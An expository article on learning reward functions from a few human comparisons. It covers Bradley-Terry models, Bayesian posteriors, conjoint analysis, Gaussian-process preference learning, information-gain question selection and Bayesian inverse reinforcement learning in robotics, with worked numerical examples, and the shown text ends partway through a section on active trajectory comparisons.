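# Learning preferences from a handful of comparisons, and Bayesian reward inference

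## What a comparison says about a reward function

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person looks at two options, such as two answers to the same question or two routes for a robot, and picks the one she likes better. Each pair she is shown is called a query. From her answers, an algorithm estimates a reward function, which gives every option, including those she has never seen, a number for how much she wants it. Developers train language models on human feedback in much the same way, and Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* puts production datasets at ten thousand to a hundred thousand comparisons or more, which is more than one person will ever answer.

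Bayesian reward inference is an attempt to learn a reward function from five to twenty comparisons. It starts with a range of possible reward functions, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every answer. But five choices between two options can come out in only 32 ways, which is far too few to single out one reward function among all those that could score any paragraph. The rest of the information must come from a source other than the person's answers, and methods differ mostly in which source they use.

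The problem matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people will answer only a few questions about what they want, and everything the system later does for them depends on those answers. A system with a usable measure of its uncertainty can ask another question or refrain from acting when a wrong guess would do harm.

### From choices to numbers

Numbers can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options if those preferences meet two conditions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) sets out these classical conditions, which go back to work in economics in the 1950s. First, if the person thinks x is better than y, they must not also think y is better than x. Second, if they think x is no better than z, and z is no better than y, they must also think x is no better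 than y. A person whose preferences meet both conditions behaves as if each option had a number and they always chose the option with the higher number. Economists call these numbers utilities, and machine learning researchers call them rewards.

People sometimes change their minds when they see the same comparison again. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) showed people pairs of app screens designed by a language model, and later asked 13 of them to look again at the 106 pairs that had split the group most evenly. They kept 92.7% of their choices. This probably overstates their consistency, since they could see their original choices.

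So the standard models add noise. Suppose that at the moment of choosing, a random disturbance shifts each option's number up or down, and the person takes whichever is then higher. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that she picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of zero between the rewards gives a chance of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Gaussian disturbances lead instead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two usually fit data about equally well. Their paper collects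 reasons for preferring the Bradley-Terry form, and the simplest is that odds multiply along a chain. If someone picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, the model puts A over C at 6 to 1.

Ten options make 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but under Bradley-Terry nine numbers determine all 45, so nobody has to ask about every pair. However, the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the model's main limitations. If a person's preferences are circular, the model is misspecified.

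### Only differences count

The formula depends on the rewards only through the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 100 to every option's reward doesn't change any predicted choice. Statisticians choose a baseline by convention, for instance by making all the rewards sum to zero, but we still can't tell from the comparison whether a person who picks A over B loves both or detests both.

Comparisons leave even more of the reward function undetermined for language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method is practical because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. For the same reason, these comparisons carry no information about whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

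The scale of the rewards is uncertain too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the reward by a coefficient, β, that represents how reliably the person picks what she prefers. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether she has strong preferences or chooses reliably.

An answer gives information only about the ways the two options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a small grid with a rug in it, where the reward is a weighted sum of three things: going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. The person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it. If she never makes mistakes, that one answer rules out every set of weights that rewards walking on the rug, which is half of all the candidates. It gives no information about the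 weight on reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

### Five answers, worked through

Suppose a reader compares five pairs of answers, each with a shorter and a longer one, and picks the shorter answer in four of them. We consider three hypotheses about her. She may like short answers and pick the shorter one with probability 0.8, like long answers and pick the shorter one with probability 0.2, or not care about length and pick the shorter one with probability 0.5. In the Bradley-Terry model, being short adds 1.39 to an answer's reward under the first hypothesis, subtracts 1.39 under the second, and has no effect under the third.

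Maximum likelihood chooses the hypothesis that makes the observed choices most probable. If she likes short answers, the probability of her particular sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.082. If she likes long ones, it is about 0.0013, and if she doesn't care, it is 0.031. So maximum likelihood selects "likes short answers" and stops there. If the analyst allowed every probability from zero to one instead of only three, the estimate would still be 0.8, the fraction of comparisons in which she picked the short answer.

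Bayes' rule uses the same three numbers, called likelihoods, but multiplies each by a prior, the probability of that hypothesis before she answered. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posterior, the probability after the answers. If the priors are equal, they cancel, so the hypothesis with likelihood 0.082 has a posterior of 0.082 divided by the sum of the likelihoods, about 0.114, which is 0.72.

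| Hypothesis | Likelihood of her answers | Posterior, equal priors | Prior from earlier readers | Posterior with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | 0.082 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Likes long answers | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Doesn't care about length | 0.031 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The last two columns assume we have records of earlier readers, of whom 60% liked short answers, 30% liked long ones and 10% didn't care about length. With the same five answers from her, the probability that she doesn't care about length falls from 0.27 to 0.06. Her answers favour "likes short answers" over "doesn't care" by about 2.6 to 1, while the records favour it by 6 to 1. The records therefore affect this conclusion more than her own answers do, and the extra confidence is unjustified if she is unusual.

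The prior matters much less when the alternative is "likes long answers". Her answers multiply the odds of "likes short answers" relative to it by 64, so almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion. Five comparisons can be plenty to distinguish hypotheses that predict opposite behaviour, but nearly useless when the predictions are similar.

### When all the answers agree

If she picks the shorter answer all five times, the probability that best fits her choices is 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula reaches 1 only when the gap in reward is infinite. Glickman (2026) gives the same case in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, with two players, one of whom has won five games in a row. He points out that the infinite estimate is an accurate summary of the likelihood but a poor prediction, since the loser might well win the sixth game.

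With the three hypotheses and equal priors, the posterior is 0.91 for liking short answers and 0.09 for not caring, so the probability that she picks the shorter answer next time is 0.77. That prediction could not have exceeded 0.8, the highest probability on the list, so a prior that allows every probability is a fairer test. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces the trouble with maximum likelihood to a hidden assumption that all reward gaps are equally probable in advance, however large. Nearly all of that range consists of enormous gaps. The paper instead treats all probabilities of beating an average opponent as equally probable, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each player's record. With the same addition to the reader's record, she has picked the shorter answer six times in seven, which gives a probability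 of 0.86 and a reward gap of 1.79.

How many imaginary results to add is a judgement, and Glickman suggests making it by imagining that A has beaten B once, with nothing else known, and asking what chance A should have next time. Answering two-thirds amounts to adding one full win and one full loss, while answering 0.99 amounts to adding about a hundredth of each. If A wins all of the first five comparisons, the two estimates of A's chance are still far apart, at 0.86 and 0.998. If A wins all of the first five hundred, they are 0.998 and 0.99998, and hardly anyone would care about the difference.

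Unanimity on a single pair is only the simplest way for maximum likelihood to fail. The mathematician L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten something in the other. Five comparisons among ten different answers can never meet this condition, because each answer appears only once and so has either never lost or never won. Data for language models are often this sparse. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) observes that in practice each pair may have only one label, or a few at most, while the model being fitted can have billions of adjustable numbers. If each such label is treated as certain, only an infinite reward difference can match it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this affects both direct optimisation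 and the training of reward models (neural networks that stand in for the reward function).

In practice, engineers add a penalty on large rewards. The Stanford course shows that the common squared penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so engineers who add it are still using a prior. This prior keeps the estimates finite by pulling all options towards equal rewards, but it contains no information about what people tend to like. The penalised fit also yields only one reward function, whereas the full posterior keeps every candidate along with its probability. Jeon and colleagues note that the exact posterior is often intractable to compute, in which case researchers approximate it or fall back on maximum likelihood.

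### What "few-shot" counts

Papers in this field often describe a method as few-shot. The term refers only to the number of labels that the new person supplies. The method may also depend on text used to pretrain a language model, labels from other people, and someone's choice of which features of the options to consider.

In Peng and colleagues' study of app screens, for example, a new user makes eight comparisons, which takes two or three minutes. The method also uses 12,000 judgements from 20 earlier participants, who each spent roughly two and a half to four hours comparing 600 pairs. It models the new user as a weighted mixture of those 20 people, so her eight answers only have to set the weights. In a test with 12 new users, participants preferred the screens chosen for them this way to all the alternatives, including screens generated from their own written descriptions of what they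 like. Eight answers were enough because the method already had data on how tastes in app design vary.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns its features in advance from synthetic data, then uses 15 comparisons from each new user only to choose among them. Among 28 volunteers, its personalised answers beat those of the language model GPT-4o 67% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, from 57.4% to 76.6%, is wide but lies above 50%. *FSPO* (2025) also starts from synthetic users and conditions on a few pairs from the real one, and its results improve with more pairs. *CoPL* (2025) examines a setting where each user provides only a handful of labels, but there are enough users that the total is large.

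Even the worked example had help of this kind. Five comparisons revealed a lot because somebody had already decided to ask about length and had narrowed the possibilities to three. If the reader actually cared about tone, and the shorter answers happened to be friendlier, the calculation would have given the same result.

Glickman's main example suggests that outside information can still help after a hundred comparisons. In the 2025 Major League Baseball season, each of 30 teams played 162 games, and maximum likelihood gave no infinite estimates. Still, when he tuned the strength of the prior by how well the model predicted games held out of the fit, the best setting was equivalent to giving every team 40 imaginary wins and 40 imaginary losses. This cut the estimated chance of the strongest team beating the weakest from 0.80 to 0.71. However, baseball teams are closely matched and there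 are 30 strengths to estimate, whereas the reader with five answers had one trait with three possible values. It is unclear whether there is a real threshold at a hundred comparisons, or whether the need for outside information fades gradually, at a rate that depends on how many separate things about the person are still unknown.

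## Bayesian preference elicitation over listed attributes, from 1927

Psychologists, market researchers and decision analysts were learning preferences from short questionnaires long before anyone trained a neural reward model. Their methods need few answers mainly because someone describes the options in advance, usually as a list of attributes such as price and weight. The answers are then needed only to estimate how much each attribute matters to the person.

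### Thurstone's scale and conjoint analysis

The Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the random disturbances are Gaussian (bell-shaped), goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an object has no fixed value in a person's mind. If A and B have average values f(A) and f(B), and each value varies independently with standard deviation σ, then

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

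where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A gap of one σ between the averages gives a probability of 0.76. Bradley and Terry's model of 1952 has a logistic curve in place of Φ.

As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, researchers traditionally applied both models to a fixed set of labels, each with its own number. This approach can't predict preferences for an object that nobody has compared yet. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden extended this kind of model to include measured features, so that people's choices among some options could inform predictions about other options.

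Conjoint analysis, which market researchers developed in the same decade, describes a product only by its attributes. Each level of each attribute has a number called its part-worth, and a product's reward is the sum of the part-worths of its levels. Four attributes with three levels each make 81 possible laptops, but if we set the part-worth of one level of each attribute to zero as a baseline, we need to estimate only eight part-worths.

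Eight is still a lot to estimate from one person's handful of answers, so analysts often use hierarchical Bayes, which assumes that each respondent's part-worths are drawn from a distribution across the population. The analyst estimates that distribution from everyone's answers at once and uses it as the prior for each respondent.

Suppose that long battery life adds 1.0 to a laptop's reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across respondents. One respondent's answers alone give an estimate of 3.0, with a standard error of 1.0 because she answered only a few questions. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its variance, which is 4 for the population and 1 for her answers, giving a combined estimate of 1.4. If she had answered sixteen times as many questions, her standard error would fall to about 0.25 and the combined estimate would rise to 2.6. Statisticians call this use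 of other respondents' data "borrowing strength", though with so few answers from her, the first combined estimate mostly reflects the other respondents' preferences.

### Asking only what the decision needs

Someone who wants advice on one decision doesn't have to reveal her whole reward function. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a questioning method on this idea and applied it to pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The two tests then available could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. The usual recommendation was to test every woman over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about these outcomes. There were more than 70 possible outcomes, and even a simplified description of a woman's preferences took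 27 numbers.

Chajewska and colleagues use the distribution of preferences in a population as their prior, which analysts can estimate from databases that medical centres already keep. In each question, the person compares getting an outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. A traditional interview repeats the question with different odds until she is indifferent, which takes a long time, and her answers are least reliable near that point. Chajewska and colleagues' method can instead move to a different outcome after every answer.

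The program picks the question with the highest value of information. To calculate this for a candidate question, it works out which decision would be best after each possible answer and how good that decision would be, averages over the answers, and subtracts the expected value of deciding now. A question that couldn't change the decision has a value of zero, however much it would reveal about the woman. The program stops asking when the expected loss from deciding immediately falls below a set threshold, so the number of questions varies with the threshold and the person.

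The weakness is that the calculation covers only the next question. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that if no single answer can change the decision, the method will never select a question, even when two answers together would change it.

For example, suppose a traveller values her usual holiday at 0.8. The value of a new one is the average of two unknowns, the food and the climate, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to her. Its expected value is 0.5, and one favourable answer raises that only to 0.75, so neither question has any value on its own. But there is a one in four chance that both answers are favourable and she gains 0.2 by switching, so the two questions together are worth 0.05. She needs the second question only if the first answer is favourable, so starting to ask is worthwhile if the effort of answering each question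 offsets less than about 0.033 of that value.

Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as one planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the person's reward function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes its decision and stops. The model also allows for mistaken answers, whereas Chajewska and colleagues treat every answer as a firm constraint. The planning is hard because reward functions and gambles both vary continuously, so Boutilier approximates the value of each question in advance instead of solving the problem during the interview.

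One-step calculations are still common. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) applies them to recommender systems, where the value calculated is that of the top recommendation. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026), each step in the search for the best design is either an evaluation, which uses 5 units of the budget, or a request for a comparison, which uses 1. On four benchmark problems with a budget of 150 units, mixing the two improved results about as fast early on as asking for comparisons alone, and finished level with or ahead of every alternative.

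### Gaussian-process preference learning, step by step

Conjoint analysis usually assumes that attributes contribute separately to the reward. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, made the looser assumption that options with similar attributes tend to have similar rewards.

They begin with a kernel, a formula for how similar two options are. A simple one is

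K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′)

where κ controls how fast similarity fades. With κ = 1, two identical options have a similarity of 1, options one unit apart have 0.61, and options three units apart have 0.01. The prior treats the rewards of any set of options as jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and the kernel as their covariance. Before any answers, every option has the same expected reward. If one turns out to be better than expected, the expected rewards of its neighbours rise too.

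Chu and Ghahramani use Thurstone's formula for the likelihood. The resulting posterior is no longer Gaussian and has no convenient formula, so they use Laplace's approximation, which finds the most probable set of rewards and centers a Gaussian on it, with a spread that matches the posterior's curvature there. They show that finding this set is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak.

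To predict a choice between two new options, r and s, the kernel links their rewards to those of the options the person has already compared. This gives an expected gap between the two rewards, and a variance for that gap:

P(r over s) = Φ(expected gap / √(2σ² + variance of the gap))

The less the answers reveal about r and s, the closer this is to 0.5.

Suppose dishes differ only in how spicy they are, from 0 to 10, and a diner prefers a dish at 1 to a dish at 4. With κ = 1 and √2 σ = 1, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.73 that she would make the same choice again and 0.62 that she would prefer 2 to 5. Laplace's approximation gives 0.70 and 0.60. The exact probability that she would prefer 8 to 10 is still 0.50, because neither dish is much like the ones she compared. A model with a single weight for spiciness would predict that she probably prefers 8 to 10 as well. That model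 learns more from her one answer if her taste is that simple, but its prediction will be wrong if she dislikes medium heat and loves very hot food.

The analyst also has to set κ and σ, and Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that make the observed comparisons most probable overall. Using a separate κ for each attribute can reveal that some attributes don't matter, but it requires estimating every κ from only five answers.

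Benavoli and Azzimonti later described a way to sample from the exact posterior, which avoids Laplace's approximation. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) challenges the assumption that one reward function can rank everything, and extends the method to circular preferences.

### Choosing questions by information gain

In 2005, Chu and Ghahramani suggested using the method to choose questions by finding the comparison that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward function. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gave a practical way to calculate this reduction.

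Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. The answer to a question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits if one has a probability of 0.9, and zero if it is certain. Write θ for the unknown reward function, y for the answer to a candidate question, and H for entropy. The expected information gain is

gain = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ given y)

This is awkward to compute. It needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of a distribution over whole functions isn't even well defined. But we can split the joint uncertainty about θ and y in two ways, starting with either one:

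H(θ) + H(y given θ) = H(y) + H(θ given y)

where the conditional terms are averages. Rearranging gives

gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y given θ)

Every entropy is now that of a yes-or-no answer and can be computed from the current posterior. The first term is high when the overall prediction is uncertain, and the second is low when each candidate reward function alone makes a confident prediction. A good question is therefore one for which the candidates make confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues named this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

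The table shows the calculation for two equally probable candidates and three possible questions, each asking whether the person prefers A to B.

| Chance of A under candidate 1 | Chance of A under candidate 2 | Entropy of overall prediction | Average entropy under each candidate | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

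A rule based only on the overall prediction would rate the first and last questions equally, even though the two answers to the first are equally likely whichever candidate is right.

The same formula applies to the reader who picked the shorter answer four times out of five. With equal priors on the three hypotheses about her, the first question about length had an expected gain of 0.19 bits. A sixth such question has an expected gain of only 0.07 bits, though 0.93 bits of uncertainty remain, because the two hypotheses that are still plausible predict similar choices.

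For Gaussian processes, Houlsby and colleagues derive an approximate formula that needs only the mean μ and variance v of the reward gap between the two options. With the noise scaled as in the spice example, and h(p) as the entropy of an answer with probability p,

gain ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(v + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(v + C²))) / √(v + C²)

where C is about 1.04. Before the diner has answered anything, comparing dishes at 1 and 4 has an expected gain of about 0.40 bits. Comparing 4 with 4.1 has an expected gain below 0.01 bits, although the predicted probability is 0.5 in both cases.

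A poor approximation of the posterior can lead to much less informative questions. Houlsby and colleagues measured this loss on a cancer dataset, where the task was classification. Choosing questions with Laplace's approximation lost about 41% of the expected information, while expectation propagation, a more accurate method, lost about 7%.

They then compared BALD with other rules on classification and preference tasks. It clearly beat random questions on both. In the classification tests, every other rule needed more labels on average to reach the same accuracy, though the closest needed a median of only 1.4 more. The evidence on preferences is weaker because no person answered any questions. The researchers instead derived the comparisons from three datasets of measured quantities. They also report that BALD sometimes did badly on its first few questions, possibly because the kernel settings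 were fixed and the model overfitted. They suggest choosing the first few questions at random, but this would use up a large share of the questions if the person will only answer five.

BALD also selects questions without reference to a particular decision, so it may ask about preferences that would never affect what the system does. Selecting questions by value of information avoids this, but requires someone to specify the decision beforehand.

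### How few comparisons could be enough

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, asked how many answers it takes to recover a person's complete ranking of n objects. With no assumptions about the ranking, there are n! possibilities. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so recovering the ranking takes at least log₂(n!) answers, or about 525 for 100 objects.

Jamieson and Nowak suppose instead that each object has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and that the person has an ideal point in that space and always prefers the closer of two objects. Each comparison has a boundary halfway between its two objects, and the answer shows which side of it the ideal point lies on. The boundaries cut the space into cells, and every point in a cell produces the same ranking. For n objects, the number of cells grows only as n^(2d), so the minimum number of comparisons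 is on the order of 2d log₂(n). For 100 objects in two dimensions, that is about 27 bits. An exact count gives 12,092,026 possible rankings, or 23.5 bits, so at least 24 questions are needed.

Getting near this minimum requires choosing questions based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak's procedure takes the objects in random order and asks about a pair only if the objects' positions and the previous answers don't already determine the result. In simulations with 100 objects, it never needed more than twice the minimum. Choosing pairs at random requires asking about nearly all 4,950 pairs to determine the ranking.

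These results depend on knowing every position exactly and on the person never contradicting her own ranking. The efficient procedure is efficient only on average, when all possible rankings are equally probable. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the objects can require n − 1 questions, or 99 for 100 objects.

Wrong answers also increase the number of comparisons needed. A person may give the same wrong answer whenever she sees the same pair, so repeating a question doesn't help. Jamieson and Nowak instead settle a doubtful pair by comparing both objects with several others and taking a vote. They tested this on people's judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. In two dimensions the method used 14.5% of all pairs, roughly 700 comparisons, and the resulting rankings still disagreed with people's judgements on 31% of pairs. Much of this disagreement came from the two-dimensional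 positions assigned to the signals rather than the voting, because rankings read directly off those positions disagreed on 23%.

Most decisions don't need a complete ranking. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an optician, who can find a good prescription among millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions. The optician can do this because they already understand how the prescriptions relate to one another.

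### Where the information comes from

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) learns preferences over listed attributes without using probabilities. It keeps the set of part-worths consistent with every answer so far and designs the next question to shrink that set. The method assumes that people never make mistakes, since one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true part-worths.

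Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, measured the effect of a similar assumption. They compared their Bayesian method with one that turns each answer into a hard constraint, using eight real datasets with 20 to 80 simulated comparisons. They scored how strongly each method supported the true order of the options. Hard constraints did slightly better on seven of the eight datasets when all the answers were correct, but the Bayesian method did better on all eight when 30% were wrong. On the dataset with the largest difference, the score for hard constraints fell from 0.959 to 0.799, and the Bayesian score from 0.936 to 0.856.

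Their system also addresses Boutilier's objection to looking only one question ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used in the Go program AlphaGo, to simulate sequences of future questions and answers before choosing the next question. In tests on simulated people, with two to eight questions, six to ten options and two to five criteria, it left less uncertainty than six other ways of choosing questions, and random choice did worst. The advantage generally grew with the number of questions. However, the tests measured only the remaining uncertainty, and a method can leave little uncertainty while still being wrong about a person's preferences. Real people may also answer less predictably than simulated ones.

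Determining an arbitrary ranking of eight options takes at least 16 answers, but the system has only eight. Its prior gives every candidate equal weight, so it contains no data from other people. The missing information comes from whoever set up the problem. They listed the criteria, scored every option on each one, and specified that a higher score is never worse and that the total is a sum.

It is easy enough to list the attributes that matter in a laptop, but much harder to list everything that someone might like about a paragraph. A Gaussian process doesn't need a list if somebody supplies a kernel, and Benavoli and Azzimonti note that researchers can define kernels directly on images and graphs. Somebody still has to decide what makes two images similar. A kernel that compares colours will treat two portraits with similar colours as nearly the same option, even if the person choosing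 cares only about who is in the picture.

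## Inferring reward functions in robotics, from 2000

A robot chooses among sequences of movements, and there are far too many for anyone to list or score. Researchers therefore began by recording how people act, rather than asking them questions, and inferring a reward function that would explain the behavior. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine learning algorithms for it in 2000. Researchers later turned to comparisons for tasks that people find hard to demonstrate.

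### Working backwards from behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is less than 1. We can see which actions the person takes in which states, but not the rewards.

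Ng and Russell's method returns a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one. They give the example of someone who keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain this behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a posterior over reward functions.

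They assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn as much reward as possible but sometimes chooses badly. If R is a candidate reward function, the probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a in s, given R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / (the sum of exp(α Q\*) over all actions in s)

where Q\* is the total discounted reward that the person can expect if they take action a now and act optimally from then on. The number α represents how reliably they choose good actions. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q\* in place of the rewards.

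For example, suppose someone in a hallway can turn left towards a kitchen, three moves away, or right into a lab, one move away, and the trip ends on arrival. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 2. If the kitchen is worth 2 to her and the lab 1, turning left has a Q\* of 2 × 0.9³, or 1.46, and turning right has 0.9, so she turns left with probability 0.75. If both rooms are worth 1, that probability is 0.42. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing her turn left raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.64.

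The prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a bell-shaped or similar prior centred on zero if most states probably don't matter, and a prior that favours extreme values if a few states are goals. For adventure games, in which a player looks for treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, much like the Gaussian-process assumption that similar options have similar rewards.

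They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were programs that had learned to act fairly well but not perfectly. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the robot must act on the posterior immediately, the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. But averaging can hide important disagreement among the possible reward functions. If crossing a rug is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the owner, the average is zero, and the robot will cross the rug whenever that is shorter. If the robot can ask a question first, it often should.

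### Why every sample requires planning

The posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward function and proposes a small change. If the change raises the posterior probability, the algorithm accepts it. If the new probability is, say, a third of the old one, it accepts the change one time in three. After enough steps, the reward functions it passes through are approximately draws from the posterior.

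Calculating that probability takes the most computation. It depends on Q\*, which depends on what the person would do after her first action. We could work this out by hand for the hallway, but for a building with a thousand rooms we would have to find the best policy for the whole building, and each proposed reward function may have a different best policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the standard method may have to solve this planning problem thousands of times.

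Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the computation by keeping the best policy from the previous step. A small change in the rewards usually changes the best policy only slightly, if at all, so a few updates are enough to correct it. They prove that under a uniform prior the number of sampling steps grows only as the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows, with α fixed. Shrinking the rewards is equivalent to lowering α, so in effect the guarantee covers demonstrators who choose less reliably as the task gets larger.

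*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* samples the values and derives the rewards from them, rather than the reverse. This takes little more than a subtraction, because the reward in a state is the value of acting there minus the discounted value of what comes next. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk in tests and works when states vary continuously.

### Actions as answers

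Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation, which decision analysts were already studying with questionnaires. Each action is evidence about a person's preferences, as each answer to a questionnaire is. Unlike answers, actions affect which choices come later. An observer also usually can't decide what situations the person will face, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis don't consider how to choose questions.

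Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a joint prior on reward functions and policies. In the simplest version, the model draws a reward function and then a number for how reliably the person acts, and these determine her policy. The posterior covers both what she wants and how well she pursues it. If some of her actions were probably mistakes under the posterior, the robot can compute a policy that serves her preferences better than her own behaviour did. They report large improvements of this kind.

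They call the way the 2007 model combines rewards and policies ad hoc, and probably the model's weakest point. In their exploratory tests, the model's results depended mostly on the reward function it started from, and it improved on that function only slightly, though consistently.

Jeon and colleagues later extended the idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options, each matched to something the robot could do. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with the reliability coefficient β times the reward of the matching robot behaviour.

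| What the person does | Options she chose from | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory she could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
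| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |

Every row has the same form of likelihood, so one posterior can combine them all. The table also shows why a demonstration can be worth many comparisons. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, while a choice among 1,000 trajectories could supply almost ten. In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, the comparison rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug. One demonstration rules out those too, along with reward functions that favour getting the rug dirty or staying away from the goal.

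The extra information from a demonstration depends on an assumption about what else she could have done. We know both options in a comparison because the robot presented them, but we have to guess the alternatives to a demonstration. If we include a route she never considered or couldn't steer the robot along, the model will wrongly infer that she rejected it.

### One round of active comparisons

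People often can't demonstrate what they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of controlling a robot arm with many joints and driving aggressively through a manoeuvre. They therefore ask people to compare two trajectories. Comparisons also make the likelihood computable without solving a planning problem, since the program only has to score two complete trajectories.

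The score is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is a list of its measurements, or features, such as average speed and distance from obstacles, and w is a list of weights. Engineers usually choose the features by hand, so the program only has to learn the weights. This is conjoint analysis applied to movements, except that the program can also design the options.

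A robot carrying a mug past a laptop might have two features in its reward function, clearance from the laptop and speed. At the start of a round, the program samples w from the current distribution. Real systems draw many samples, but this example uses three, all equally probable: (1, 0), meaning only clearance matters, (0.7, 0.7), meaning both matter equally, and (0, 1), meaning only speed matters. The program then searches for a good pair of trajectories. In one candidate pair, A passes 3 units further from the laptop and B is 3 units faster. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is 0.95 for the first sample, 0.50 for the second and 0.05 for the third.

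If the person picks A, the program reweights the samples by Bayes' rule. The probability that only clearance matters rises from 0.33 to 0.64, the probability that both matter stays at 0.33, and the probability that only speed matters falls to 0.03. The next question should distinguish between the first two possibilities. Repeating the first question has an expected information gain of 0.26 bits, compared with 0.60 bits for a pair in which A is again 3 units further away but B is 6 units faster. The gain is higher because someone who cares about both would now probably choose B.

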